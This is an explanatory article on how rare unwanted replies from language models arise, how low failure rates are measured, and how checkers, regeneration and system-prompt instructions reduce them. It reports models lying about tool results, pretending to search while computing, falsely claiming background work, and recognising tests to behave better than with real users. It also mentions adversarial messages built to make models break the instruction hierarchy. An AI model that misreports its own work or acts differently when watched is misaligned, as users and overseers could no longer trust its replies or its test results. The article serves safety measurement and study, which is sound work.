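# Regenerating replies and adding prompt instructions to reduce rare unwanted outputs of language models

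## What are rare unwanted replies, and what can be done about them without retraining?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of writing, train them further to be useful and avoid harm, and release them as chatbots, coding assistants and parts of other software. A rare unwanted reply is one that the developer did not want, from a model that nearly always behaves well. The failure rate is the share of replies that show a particular unwanted behaviour. It can refer to all of a product's traffic or to repeated replies to a single prompt (the text the model receives), and the two rates can be very different.

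A developer can respond to bad replies by retraining the model. Without retraining, the developer can check each reply and generate another if it is bad, or add an instruction to the prompt. How much these methods help depends on how the bad replies arise.

### Why the same prompt can give a good reply and a bad one

A model does not store one answer per prompt. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then makes a weighted random draw, appends the token to the text and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls the draw. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of drawing it is

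$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two continuations are possible at some step, and at temperature 1 the good one has a 99% chance and the bad one 1%. The bad one's chance rises to about 9% at temperature 2 and falls to about 0.01% at temperature 0.5. Each token also affects the probabilities of everything after it, so one bad token early in the reply can change the rest.

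Each prompt therefore has its own chance of a bad reply, which a single try will usually not reveal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, without wording designed to get round safety training. They drew 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, and a separate model judged each reply. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single reply by always choosing the most likely next token, the reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply among the 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

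Some of this could be error by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, then over 10,000 draws it would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests, even if none of the replies were harmful. The low Olmo figure suggests such errors are rarer than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

Setting the temperature to zero does not by itself prevent unwanted replies. The software then always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so in theory the same prompt always gives the same reply, whether good or bad. Very roughly, this rounds each prompt's chance of failure to 0% or 100%. In the same experiment, Llama-3.2-1B's greedy reply was harmful on 16.6% of requests, and a user who asked again would in theory get the same harmful text.

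In practice, a model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) reports this for ChatGPT and lists floating-point arithmetic and unreliable calculations on graphics processors among the suspected causes. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), accuracy on a set of college mathematics questions varied over 20 identical runs with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed.

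### What goes wrong, and why rarity does not settle it

Unwanted replies range from silly to dangerous. The silly ones include verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. False claims by a model about its own work are more serious. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracks several kinds in ChatGPT traffic. In "lying about tools", the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. In "calculator hacking", it uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It also sometimes tells the user that work is going on in the background when nothing is running.

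Rare unwanted replies also include harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. For GPT-5.4, the measured rates ranged from about 4 per 100,000 replies for self-harm to about 207 per 100,000 for lying about tools.

These failures differ in how hard they are to spot. A word list will find most mentions of goblins, but finding an invented search result requires a record of what the tool returned.

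Rates like these sound negligible until one multiplies. Take a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, or 0.01%. A tester who reads a thousand replies has about a 90% chance of seeing none. In a billion replies there will be about 100,000. That is a realistic volume, since people send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell and colleagues point out. Their own example is a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output and a million queries a day, which gives one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, because some days bring several and others none.)

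At a rate of 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a billion replies would contain about 100,000 failures. A remedy would have to cut the rate by a factor of 100,000 to bring that down to one expected failure. Halving the rate would leave 50,000, which is a nuisance if the replies only mention goblins when they shouldn't, but far more serious if they help someone hurt themselves.

### The system prompt and how much weight it carries

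A chatbot receives the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. According to *IHEval* (2025), a test of how well models rank instructions, system prompts typically set out the model's role, its task, the output format and safety guidelines. OpenAI splits these instructions into its own system message, which ranks above the other, and a developer message from whoever builds the application. People often loosely call either one the "system prompt".

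The system prompt is more text that the token probabilities depend on. An instruction not to mention goblins makes goblin words less likely if training has taught the model to follow such instructions, but nothing in the software blocks those words.

Models learn how much weight to give a system prompt, and early chat models had not learned this well. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and strangers. They built two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had seen the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction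 were absent, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

OpenAI currently ranks system instructions highest, followed by developer, user and tool instructions. This ranking is part of what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely how the ranking works. The procedure starts with all possible replies and goes down the ranking, keeping at each level only the replies that also satisfy that level's instructions. If no replies would remain, that level's instructions are ignored. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer message forbids giving away the answer. When a student pleads for just the answer, the correct reply starts on the factoring and leaves the last step to the student.

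Guo and colleagues trained the model GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and the training strengthens those that earn a reward. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranked instruction, and a short program checked whether it had. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the share of replies that respected the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Despite this large gain, about 6% of replies still broke the instruction, though many of these tests are deliberate attacks, which ordinary users rarely attempt.

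Older models did far worse. In *Control Illusion* (2025), the models followed single constraints 74.8–90.8% of the time when nothing conflicted, but when instructions conflicted, GPT-4o obeyed the one with priority in only 40.8% of cases on average. How much a system prompt changes the likelihood of an unwanted reply depends on the model's training.

### The remedies

*Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts safety methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-training and alignment (the later training toward human values) change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how probable each reply is. Methods that act while the model generates a reply, or between generation and display, leave the parameters unchanged. The remedies below all belong to this second group.

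In checking and regenerating, a checker screens each reply before the user sees it. The checker may be a word filter, a trained classifier or another language model. Deng and colleagues also describe a chatbot, LaMDA, whose developers trained it to rate its own replies. If the checker rejects a reply, the system discards it and draws a new one from the same model for the same prompt. This step is also called resampling or, often in the research literature, rejection sampling.

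A checker's miss rate is the share of bad replies that it approves, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that it rejects. The system also needs a retry cap, which is the maximum number of draws it may make, and a fallback, such as a polite refusal, for when the checker has rejected them all. Extra draws add little computation when rejections are rare, but the checker has to run on every reply, and the user has to wait for it to finish.

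Best-of-n generates n replies every time, and the system releases the one that a scoring model ranks highest. Generation therefore takes n times as much compute, even when nothing was wrong with the first reply. This suits qualities that come in degrees, such as politeness or accuracy, where there is no obvious line between acceptable and unacceptable. But if all n candidates are bad, the user still gets the least bad one. To prevent that, a developer has to add a minimum score for release, so that the scoring model also serves as a checker.

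Adding an instruction changes the model's input, so it doesn't require anything that can recognise a bad reply. Deng and colleagues give the general example of telling the model that it is a harmless assistant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a much more specific instruction from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". An instruction adds only a few tokens to each request, but it is present in every conversation, including those that would have gone well without it, and the model may not follow it.

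Training changes the model's tendency to produce unwanted replies, and the change applies wherever the model is run. A checker or an instruction protects only the product that contains it, so another company that uses the same model without them gets the original failure rate. But training takes longer, and its effects are harder to confine. When Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on instruction conflicts, unsafe behaviour under a safety policy in the system prompt fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, but the model's win rate against an older model on ordinary chat questions also fell, from 0.71 to 0.66. If a line in a system prompt turns out to do harm, a developer can delete it in a minute.

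Regenerating and retraining are not entirely separate, because regenerated replies can be used as training data. Wallace and colleagues collected some of their training answers by generating replies repeatedly until a separate model confirmed that one obeyed the rule.

### Spread and clustered failures

An overall failure rate hides something that matters a great deal for these remedies. Imagine two models that each answer the same 100 prompts equally often, and that each fail on 1% of replies:

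- Spread: every prompt fails 1% of the time.
- Clustered: 99 prompts never fail, and one prompt fails every time.

Suppose a checker catches every bad reply and the system then draws one new reply. With spread failures, the new draw is bad only 1% of the time, so both draws are bad for one request in 10,000. With clustered failures, the new draw and any further draws are bad too, so the checker can keep a bad reply from the user only by sending the fallback. Changing the prompt might help, since different text gives different probabilities.

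Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and where a question falls can depend on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt at trickery, and estimated the chance of a harmful reply to each version. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of replying harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. After a harmful reply to the original wording, a second draw would almost certainly be harmless, but after a harmful reply to the reworded version, it would be harmful again more than a quarter of the time. These are extreme cases from a benchmark of harmful requests, so they do not show how failures divide in everyday traffic.

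## How often do such replies occur, and how is a low rate measured?

People outside the companies that run chatbots can rarely tell how often the chatbots fail in everyday use, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published failure rates for ChatGPT in a study of whether a developer can forecast these rates before releasing a model. They call their method deployment simulation.

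### Deployment simulation

Safety tests usually consist of prompts written or chosen to provoke failures. Such prompts can show that a failure is possible, but they are little help in estimating how often it occurs, because users rarely send anything like them. Models can also often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it will with users.

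Deployment simulation therefore starts from real conversations:

1. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as they can make it.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
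4. For each kind on the list, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt) labels every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues call the second step "resampling", but it only measures failures and does not prevent them. Unlike in the remedy also called resampling, no checker chooses between replies and no user receives the new one.

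The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 700,000 for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out business accounts, coding agents, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with a file attached, so the rates describe ordinary chat. The researchers tracked 20 categories, of which 11 concern harmful content and most of the others some form of dishonesty. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, with the measured rate for its predecessor alongside:

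| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Claims background work | 12.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

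Across three releases, the simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the harmful-content categories that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

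On GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2, which takes much less computation. That assumption scored better in 9 of the 20 categories, but the simulation scored better in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The clearest example is "Lying about tools", where the rate more than tripled and the simulation came within 5% of it.

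The largest error was for calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and a measured rate of 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on prompts from its own real traffic. The prompts and the model were then correct, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors persisted. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this mismatch.

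Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that change. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had another language model simulate the tool results, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and past tool results. A GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

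According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started using the method in its pre-release safety review. Outsiders can run a less accurate version using public data. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic.

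With an average error of 1.75, a single forecast can't show that a remedy has halved a failure rate. A developer could instead simulate the same conversations twice, once with a new instruction in the system prompt and once without. Both runs would use the same imperfect environment, so much of the error should cancel. Williams and colleagues compared models rather than prompts, so their results don't show how well this would work.

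### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a tester reads $n$ replies and finds nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the replies are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean replies therefore put the rate below 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues measured 20 categories of failure for GPT-5.4, and only fabricated facts had a higher rate, so a thousand clean replies could not rule out any of the other 19 at its actual rate. Ruling out a rate of 10 per 100,000 takes 30,000 clean replies.

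The bound also assumes that the replies are a random sample of the traffic being measured. Suppose a tester draws 100 replies to each of 100 prompts and finds all 10,000 clean. If failures are spread evenly over prompts, the bound is 3 in 10,000. But if each prompt either always fails or never fails, the repeat draws add no information, so the tester has only 100 observations and up to 3% of prompts could still be failing. To estimate a rate over all traffic, it is safer to draw one reply to each of 10,000 prompts.

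The measured rate also depends on how well a judge, human or automated, recognises failures. If failures occur at rate $p$ and the judge misses 40% of them, it detects them at a rate of only $0.6p$. Finding none in $n$ replies then gives an upper bound on $p$ of $5/n$ instead of $3/n$.

Searching for unknown kinds of failure takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds while keeping the overall chance of missing one at 5%. Under these assumptions, 700,000 conversations are enough to detect any kind more common than about 2.9 per 100,000, a rate that would produce an average of 20 cases. The simple $3/n$ rule would have given 0.4 per 100,000. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. How reassuring this is depends on whether the audit detects every kind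 of failure that occurs ten times. The evidence that it does is a single retrospective test on simulated traffic, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

### How many replies it takes to show a reduction

Comparing two low rates requires more replies than bounding one. Suppose a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, and a developer believes that a new instruction halves that rate. The developer collects 100,000 replies with the instruction and 100,000 without, and finds 5 failures and 10 failures respectively. If the instruction had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the instruction works.

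The standard calculation fixes two error rates in advance. A two-sided 5% test means that a useless remedy has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. A power of 80% means that a real fall of the expected size has an 80% chance of passing the test. The number of replies needed in each arm is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With $p_1 = 0.0001$ and $p_2 = 0.00005$, the terms $(1-p)$ are practically 1, and

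$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.00015}{(0.00005)^2} = 7.84 \times 60{,}000 \approx 470{,}000$$

That is nearly a million replies in total, for which one expects about 47 failures without the instruction and 24 with it.

To show that a remedy halves a low failure rate, each arm needs enough replies to produce about 47 failures without the remedy. That means about 23,000 replies in each arm for lying about tools, which occurs at a rate of 207 per 100,000, and 47 million for a failure that occurs once in a million replies. Larger effects take fewer replies to detect. A fall from 10 to 1 per 100,000 needs only about 110,000 replies in each arm, though the formula is less accurate when one arm is expected to produce only about one failure.

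False alarms by the judge push these numbers up. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10 good replies in every 100,000. That rate of 0.01% would be excellent for most purposes, but here it produces as many flags as the real failures do without the remedy. The measured rates become 20 and 15 instead of 10 and 5, so a remedy that halves the failures seems to cut them by a quarter. Detecting that reduction takes about 1.1 million replies in each arm.

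The two arms should also cover the same period. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates for a single model drifted from week to week, often by more than they changed between models. Changes to the system prompt may account for part of the drift. A developer who adds an instruction on Monday and compares that week's rate with the previous week's may credit the instruction with a difference caused by what people happened to ask. Assigning conversations to the two arms at random avoids this.

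### Rates too low to count

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Several groups have tried to estimate such rates without counting failures. Their methods need far fewer replies, but each relies on an assumption that may be impossible to confirm from those replies.

One approach is to study a deliberately worsened copy of the model. Angell and colleagues ran open models on harmful and harmless examples, took the average difference in their internal activations, and added a multiple of that difference back in while the model was writing. The altered model gives harmful replies far more often. Counting those would overstate the original's failure rate, so each one gets a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

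$$P(\text{bad}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

In this method, called importance sampling, $q$ is the altered model, $p$ is the original, and $h(x)$ is 1 if the judge calls reply $x$ bad and 0 otherwise. If the altered model gives a bad reply half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times less probable under the original, the original's failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

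Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They used this method to get their figure of 1 in 8 million for the question about xenophobic attitudes, a rate too low to measure by counting failures in 10,000 draws. The method relies on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the altered model almost never does, the sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

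Pernice and Aranguri use a worsened copy differently. They blend its token scores with the original's in varying proportions, measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request while compliance is still common, and extend the trend to the unblended original. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share rises. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the method identified the prompts that would produce at least one harmful reply in 100,000, using up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling. It also did better than importance sampling, although they did not tune importance sampling as Angell and colleagues did. They acknowledge that the trend is not guaranteed to stay straight for other models or behaviours.

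Physicists have long studied events too rare to wait for, such as a molecule changing shape. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applied one of their techniques to a tiny model trained on children's stories, with hard-to-read text as the unwanted behaviour. The procedure cuts a finished story at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or discards the new version by a rule that favours harder-to-read text. Repeating this many thousands of times produces extremely hard-to-read stories. The researchers know how strongly the rule favours such text, so they can correct for it afterwards. With about 400 million tokens for each method, this procedure reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did.

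This technique assumes that the chain of rewrites has run long enough to settle, and checks by Dorman and colleagues suggest that their estimates for the rarest outputs are right only to within an order of magnitude. It also needs a graded measure, such as reading difficulty, so that a slightly harder story counts as progress. Whether a reply invents a search result is a yes-or-no matter, so the technique can't be used for it without a graded substitute.

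All of these methods estimate the chance of failure for a given prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the rate over many prompts, using a system called RareTrap that only needs to send prompts and read replies. RareTrap turns random numbers into 40-token prompts using a small open model, and scores each reply for severity, for example by its length. It starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe replies, and generates variations whose replies are at least as severe. It then keeps the top 10% of those and repeats the process, and the probability of getting a reply that severe falls to a tenth of its previous value with each round.

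For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, three such rounds raised the threshold from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the last set exceeded the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimated probability of 3.35 in 10,000 from 3,700 prompts. Sending 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one such reply on average. But this probability applies to prompts that RareTrap generates, which are strings of tokens chosen by a geometric rule and don't resemble users' questions. Swapping the small model that helps generate them changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the numbers for comparing models under fixed conditions, and say that they do not estimate rates in deployment.

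Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most failure-prone prompts in a test. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing a bad reply and track how the highest chances grow as the number of prompts increases. They found that each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, the logarithm of the highest chance shrinks toward zero by about the same factor.

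Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking to two thirds of its size. If that pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have an exponent of about −2.7, or a chance of 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about −1.8, or 1.7%. Testers who saw no prompt fail more than once in 10,000 tries would therefore forecast that some user among 100,000 will hit a prompt that fails about one time in 60. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from readings near the surface.

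Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities of a bad reply in the test. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings for that kind of misuse. Most of these tests counted only one specific harmful sentence as a bad reply, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. The evidence on accuracy for harmful replies in general comes from a smaller experiment. The main assumption is that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. It would fail if users adapted their requests to get around a model's refusals, or if the product were put to a new use that the test didn't include.

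These five groups used harmful requests, leading questions, invented prompts or a toy model rather than a sample of everyday traffic. Counting flagged replies in real or simulated traffic is still the better evidence for ordinary failures in everyday use, wherever there are enough flagged replies to count.

### Why a filter needs a separate judge

All these measurements require a way to decide which replies are bad. A developer who has built a checker to screen replies can also use it to count failures before the filter goes live, within the limits of the checker's accuracy. But the developer cannot use it to measure how well the filter works.

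Suppose 100,000 replies include 100 bad ones, and the checker blocks 70 of them and releases the other 30. If the developer then uses the same checker to measure how many bad replies were released, it will miss those 30 again. The measured failure rate will be zero, an apparent reduction of 100%. The true reduction is about 70%, ignoring the few bad replacement replies, which the formula for the rate after filtering includes.

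The result would be the same for a checker that is no good at all. A filter that blocks every reply containing the letter "q" would also report, by its own count, that nothing unacceptable had reached a user. (A checker that is itself a language model may change its mind on a second reading and flag a few replies that it approved before. Those are mostly borderline cases, and say little about the failures that it misses consistently.)

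A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the filter's. Suppose the filter catches 70 of 100 bad replies. A second judge built on a similar model also catches 70 of the 100, but only 6 of the 30 that the filter missed. Measured with this judge, failures fall from 70 to 6, a reduction of 91%, but the true reduction is 70%. The reliability of the measurement depends on how many bad replies the judge finds among those the filter approved, and this number can be low even when the judge's overall accuracy is high.

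Williams and colleagues apply the same graders before and after release in deployment simulation, but this problem does not arise because the graders never decide which replies reach a user. Their misses are therefore not concentrated in the replies being counted, though their mistakes can still make every rate too high or too low.

There are two good ways to find out what a checker misses. The more direct is for people to read a random sample of the replies it approved, without knowing which arm of the experiment each came from. This is slow when failures are rare. By the $3/n$ rule, they would have to read 30,000 replies and find no failures to put the remaining failure rate below 10 per 100,000. The alternative is to collect replies already known to be bad and count how many the checker approves. If it catches all of 100, its miss rate is probably below 3%. The collection has to come from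 somewhere other than the checker, such as user complaints or human review, because the bad replies the checker found would not include the ones it misses. It also has to resemble the failures that occur in practice.

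## When does regenerating a reply lower the failure rate?

Regenerating replies lowers the failure rate only if the system is more likely to discard a bad reply than a good one, which requires a checker that can tell them apart at least some of the time. Suppose a model gives a bad reply 0.1% of the time. If a system discards every first reply and sends the second, the failure rate is still 0.1%, because the second reply comes from the same model and the same prompt. Picking at random from ten replies also gives 0.1%.

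### The failure rate after checking

Let $b$ be the base rate, meaning the share of the model's raw replies that are bad. Let $m$ be the checker's miss rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. For now, assume that all three are the same for every prompt and every draw, so that failures are perfectly spread. A draw then has three possible outcomes:

- The reply is bad and the checker approves it, with probability $bm$.
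- The reply is good and the checker approves it, with probability $(1-b)(1-f)$.
- The checker rejects the reply, with probability $r = b(1-m) + (1-b)f$.

Suppose the system redraws until the checker approves something. The user gets a bad reply if the first draw is bad and slips through, or if the checker rejects the first draw and the second is bad and slips through, and so on. Adding these up gives

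$$bm + r\,bm + r^2\,bm + \dots = \frac{bm}{1-r} = \frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

where the last step uses the fact that the three probabilities add up to 1.

With a base rate of 0.1%, a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probability that a reply is a failure and passes the check is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The probability that any reply passes is 0.0001 + 0.999 × 0.98 = 0.97912. Dividing the first by the second gives a failure rate after checking of about 0.0102%, roughly a tenth of the base rate.

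The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of bad replies to good ones. Checking multiplies the odds by $m/(1-f)$, which is 0.102 in this example. When bad replies are rare, it multiplies the failure rate by almost the same factor. A checker that approves bad and good replies equally often has a factor of 1, so it doesn't change the failure rate. Watts and Sokol (2024) point out in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* that any checker that approves bad replies less often than good ones lowers the failure rate.

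This factor does not depend on the number of draws. A reply approved on the fifth draw has passed the same check as one approved on the first, so it is no more likely to be good. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about code that a model regenerates until it passes a set of tests. If the tests let some wrong programs through, no number of attempts can raise accuracy past a ceiling.

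In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction that, with unlimited attempts, the share of right answers rises to the share of approved answers that are right. They used each of 12 open models to check the answers of all 12, and let the answering model try up to ten times per question. The predicted gains matched the measured ones more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected for a prediction about unlimited attempts.

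Retries do reduce the number of users who get no proper answer. Suppose the system in the example sends a refusal whenever the checker rejects a reply, without retrying. Then 0.0100% of requests get a bad reply and about 2.1% get a refusal. With one retry, 0.0102% get a bad reply and 0.04% get a refusal. The tenfold cut in bad replies therefore comes entirely from the check.

Published error rates for checkers vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training models, mostly on mathematics, compiles results that include a language model that approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those rates the factor is 0.40, so the check would cut a rare failure rate by only 60%. Another checker approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its factor is 0.033, a thirtyfold cut, but the system would need about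 1.65 draws per request on average. That checker was tested on wrong answers that researchers had made by corrupting good ones, which may be easier to catch than a model's natural mistakes.

The miss rate also depends on which model wrote the reply. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model of a different family. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to approve their own wrong solutions. A chatbot that checks its own replies will therefore probably have a higher miss rate than it would have on other models' replies.

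### What false alarms cost

In the example, about 96% of the replies the checker rejects are good, even though its error rate is lower on good replies than on bad ones. It wrongly rejects 2% of good replies and wrongly approves 10% of bad ones. Out of 100,000 first replies, 100 are bad, and the checker rejects 90 of them. It also rejects 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones.

False alarms therefore cause nearly all the redraws. Halving the false-alarm rate would almost halve the number of redraws, while halving the model's failure rate would reduce it by only about 2%. Redraws are rare in this example, with an average of 1.02 draws per request. About one user in 48 waits for two or more replies instead of one.

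Running the checker can cost far more than redrawing. If one check costs $c$ times as much as one reply, the average cost per released reply is $(1+c)/(1-r)$. Watts and Sokol used a language model that reasoned at length before each verdict, and estimated $c$ at 1.41. With that checker, the system in the example would cost about 2.46 times as much as an unchecked one. Checks on first replies account for 1.41 of that, and retries, including their checks, for about 0.05. A word filter costs almost nothing to run, so when it can catch the failure, most of the added cost comes from redraws.

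The share of false alarms among rejections depends heavily on how common bad replies are, so it can be much higher in ordinary traffic than in a test full of bad replies. Watts and Sokol tested their system on a single prompt designed to trick a customer-service bot into revealing a password, and about 15% of the bot's replies were bad. The checkers rejected 137 replies, of which one was good. If checkers with the same error rates screened replies of which only 0.1% were bad, more than half of the rejected ones would be good. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single false alarm.

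The formula also assumes that after a good reply is wrongly rejected, the next good one will probably pass, but some false alarms repeat. A word filter that rejects every mention of goblins will reject every sensible reply to a question about goblins in folklore. The user waits through all the permitted draws and then gets the fallback. Stroebl and colleagues note that a checker could in principle reject every correct solution to a task, though they were unsure whether this happens in practice with code.

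### When the same prompt keeps failing

Now suppose the failures are clustered, so that one prompt in 1,000 fails every time and the others never fail. The overall failure rate is still 0.1%, and the checker is unchanged.

When a prompt always produces bad replies, the checker still approves each one with a probability of 10%. If the system redraws until the checker approves, it will eventually send a bad reply, after ten draws on average. Unlimited retries therefore leave the failure rate at exactly 0.1%, the same as without a checker, while adding delay and expense.

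A retry cap helps because it gives the checker fewer chances to make a mistake. If a prompt always produces bad replies and the checker approves 10% of them, a system that refuses after three rejections releases a bad reply with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%, compared with 10% for a system that refuses after the first rejection. Retrying is therefore worse than blocking for these prompts.

This table compares the two cases over a million requests, of which 1,000 would get a bad reply without a checker:

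| Draws allowed | Bad replies released, spread | Refusals, spread | Bad replies released, clustered | Refusals, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20,880 | 100 | 20,880 |
| 2 | 102 | 436 | 190 | 1,210 |
| 3 | 102 | 9 | 271 | 737 |
| 10 | 102 | 0 | 651 | 349 |
| No limit | 102 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The spread columns use a formula from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) for the chance of ending up with a correct answer when the number of draws is capped. Adapted to bad replies, the formula gives $\frac{bm}{1-r}(1 - r^N)$ as the share of requests that get a bad reply when the system allows $N$ draws. The clustered columns come from applying the same formula separately to the prompts that always fail and the prompts that never do.

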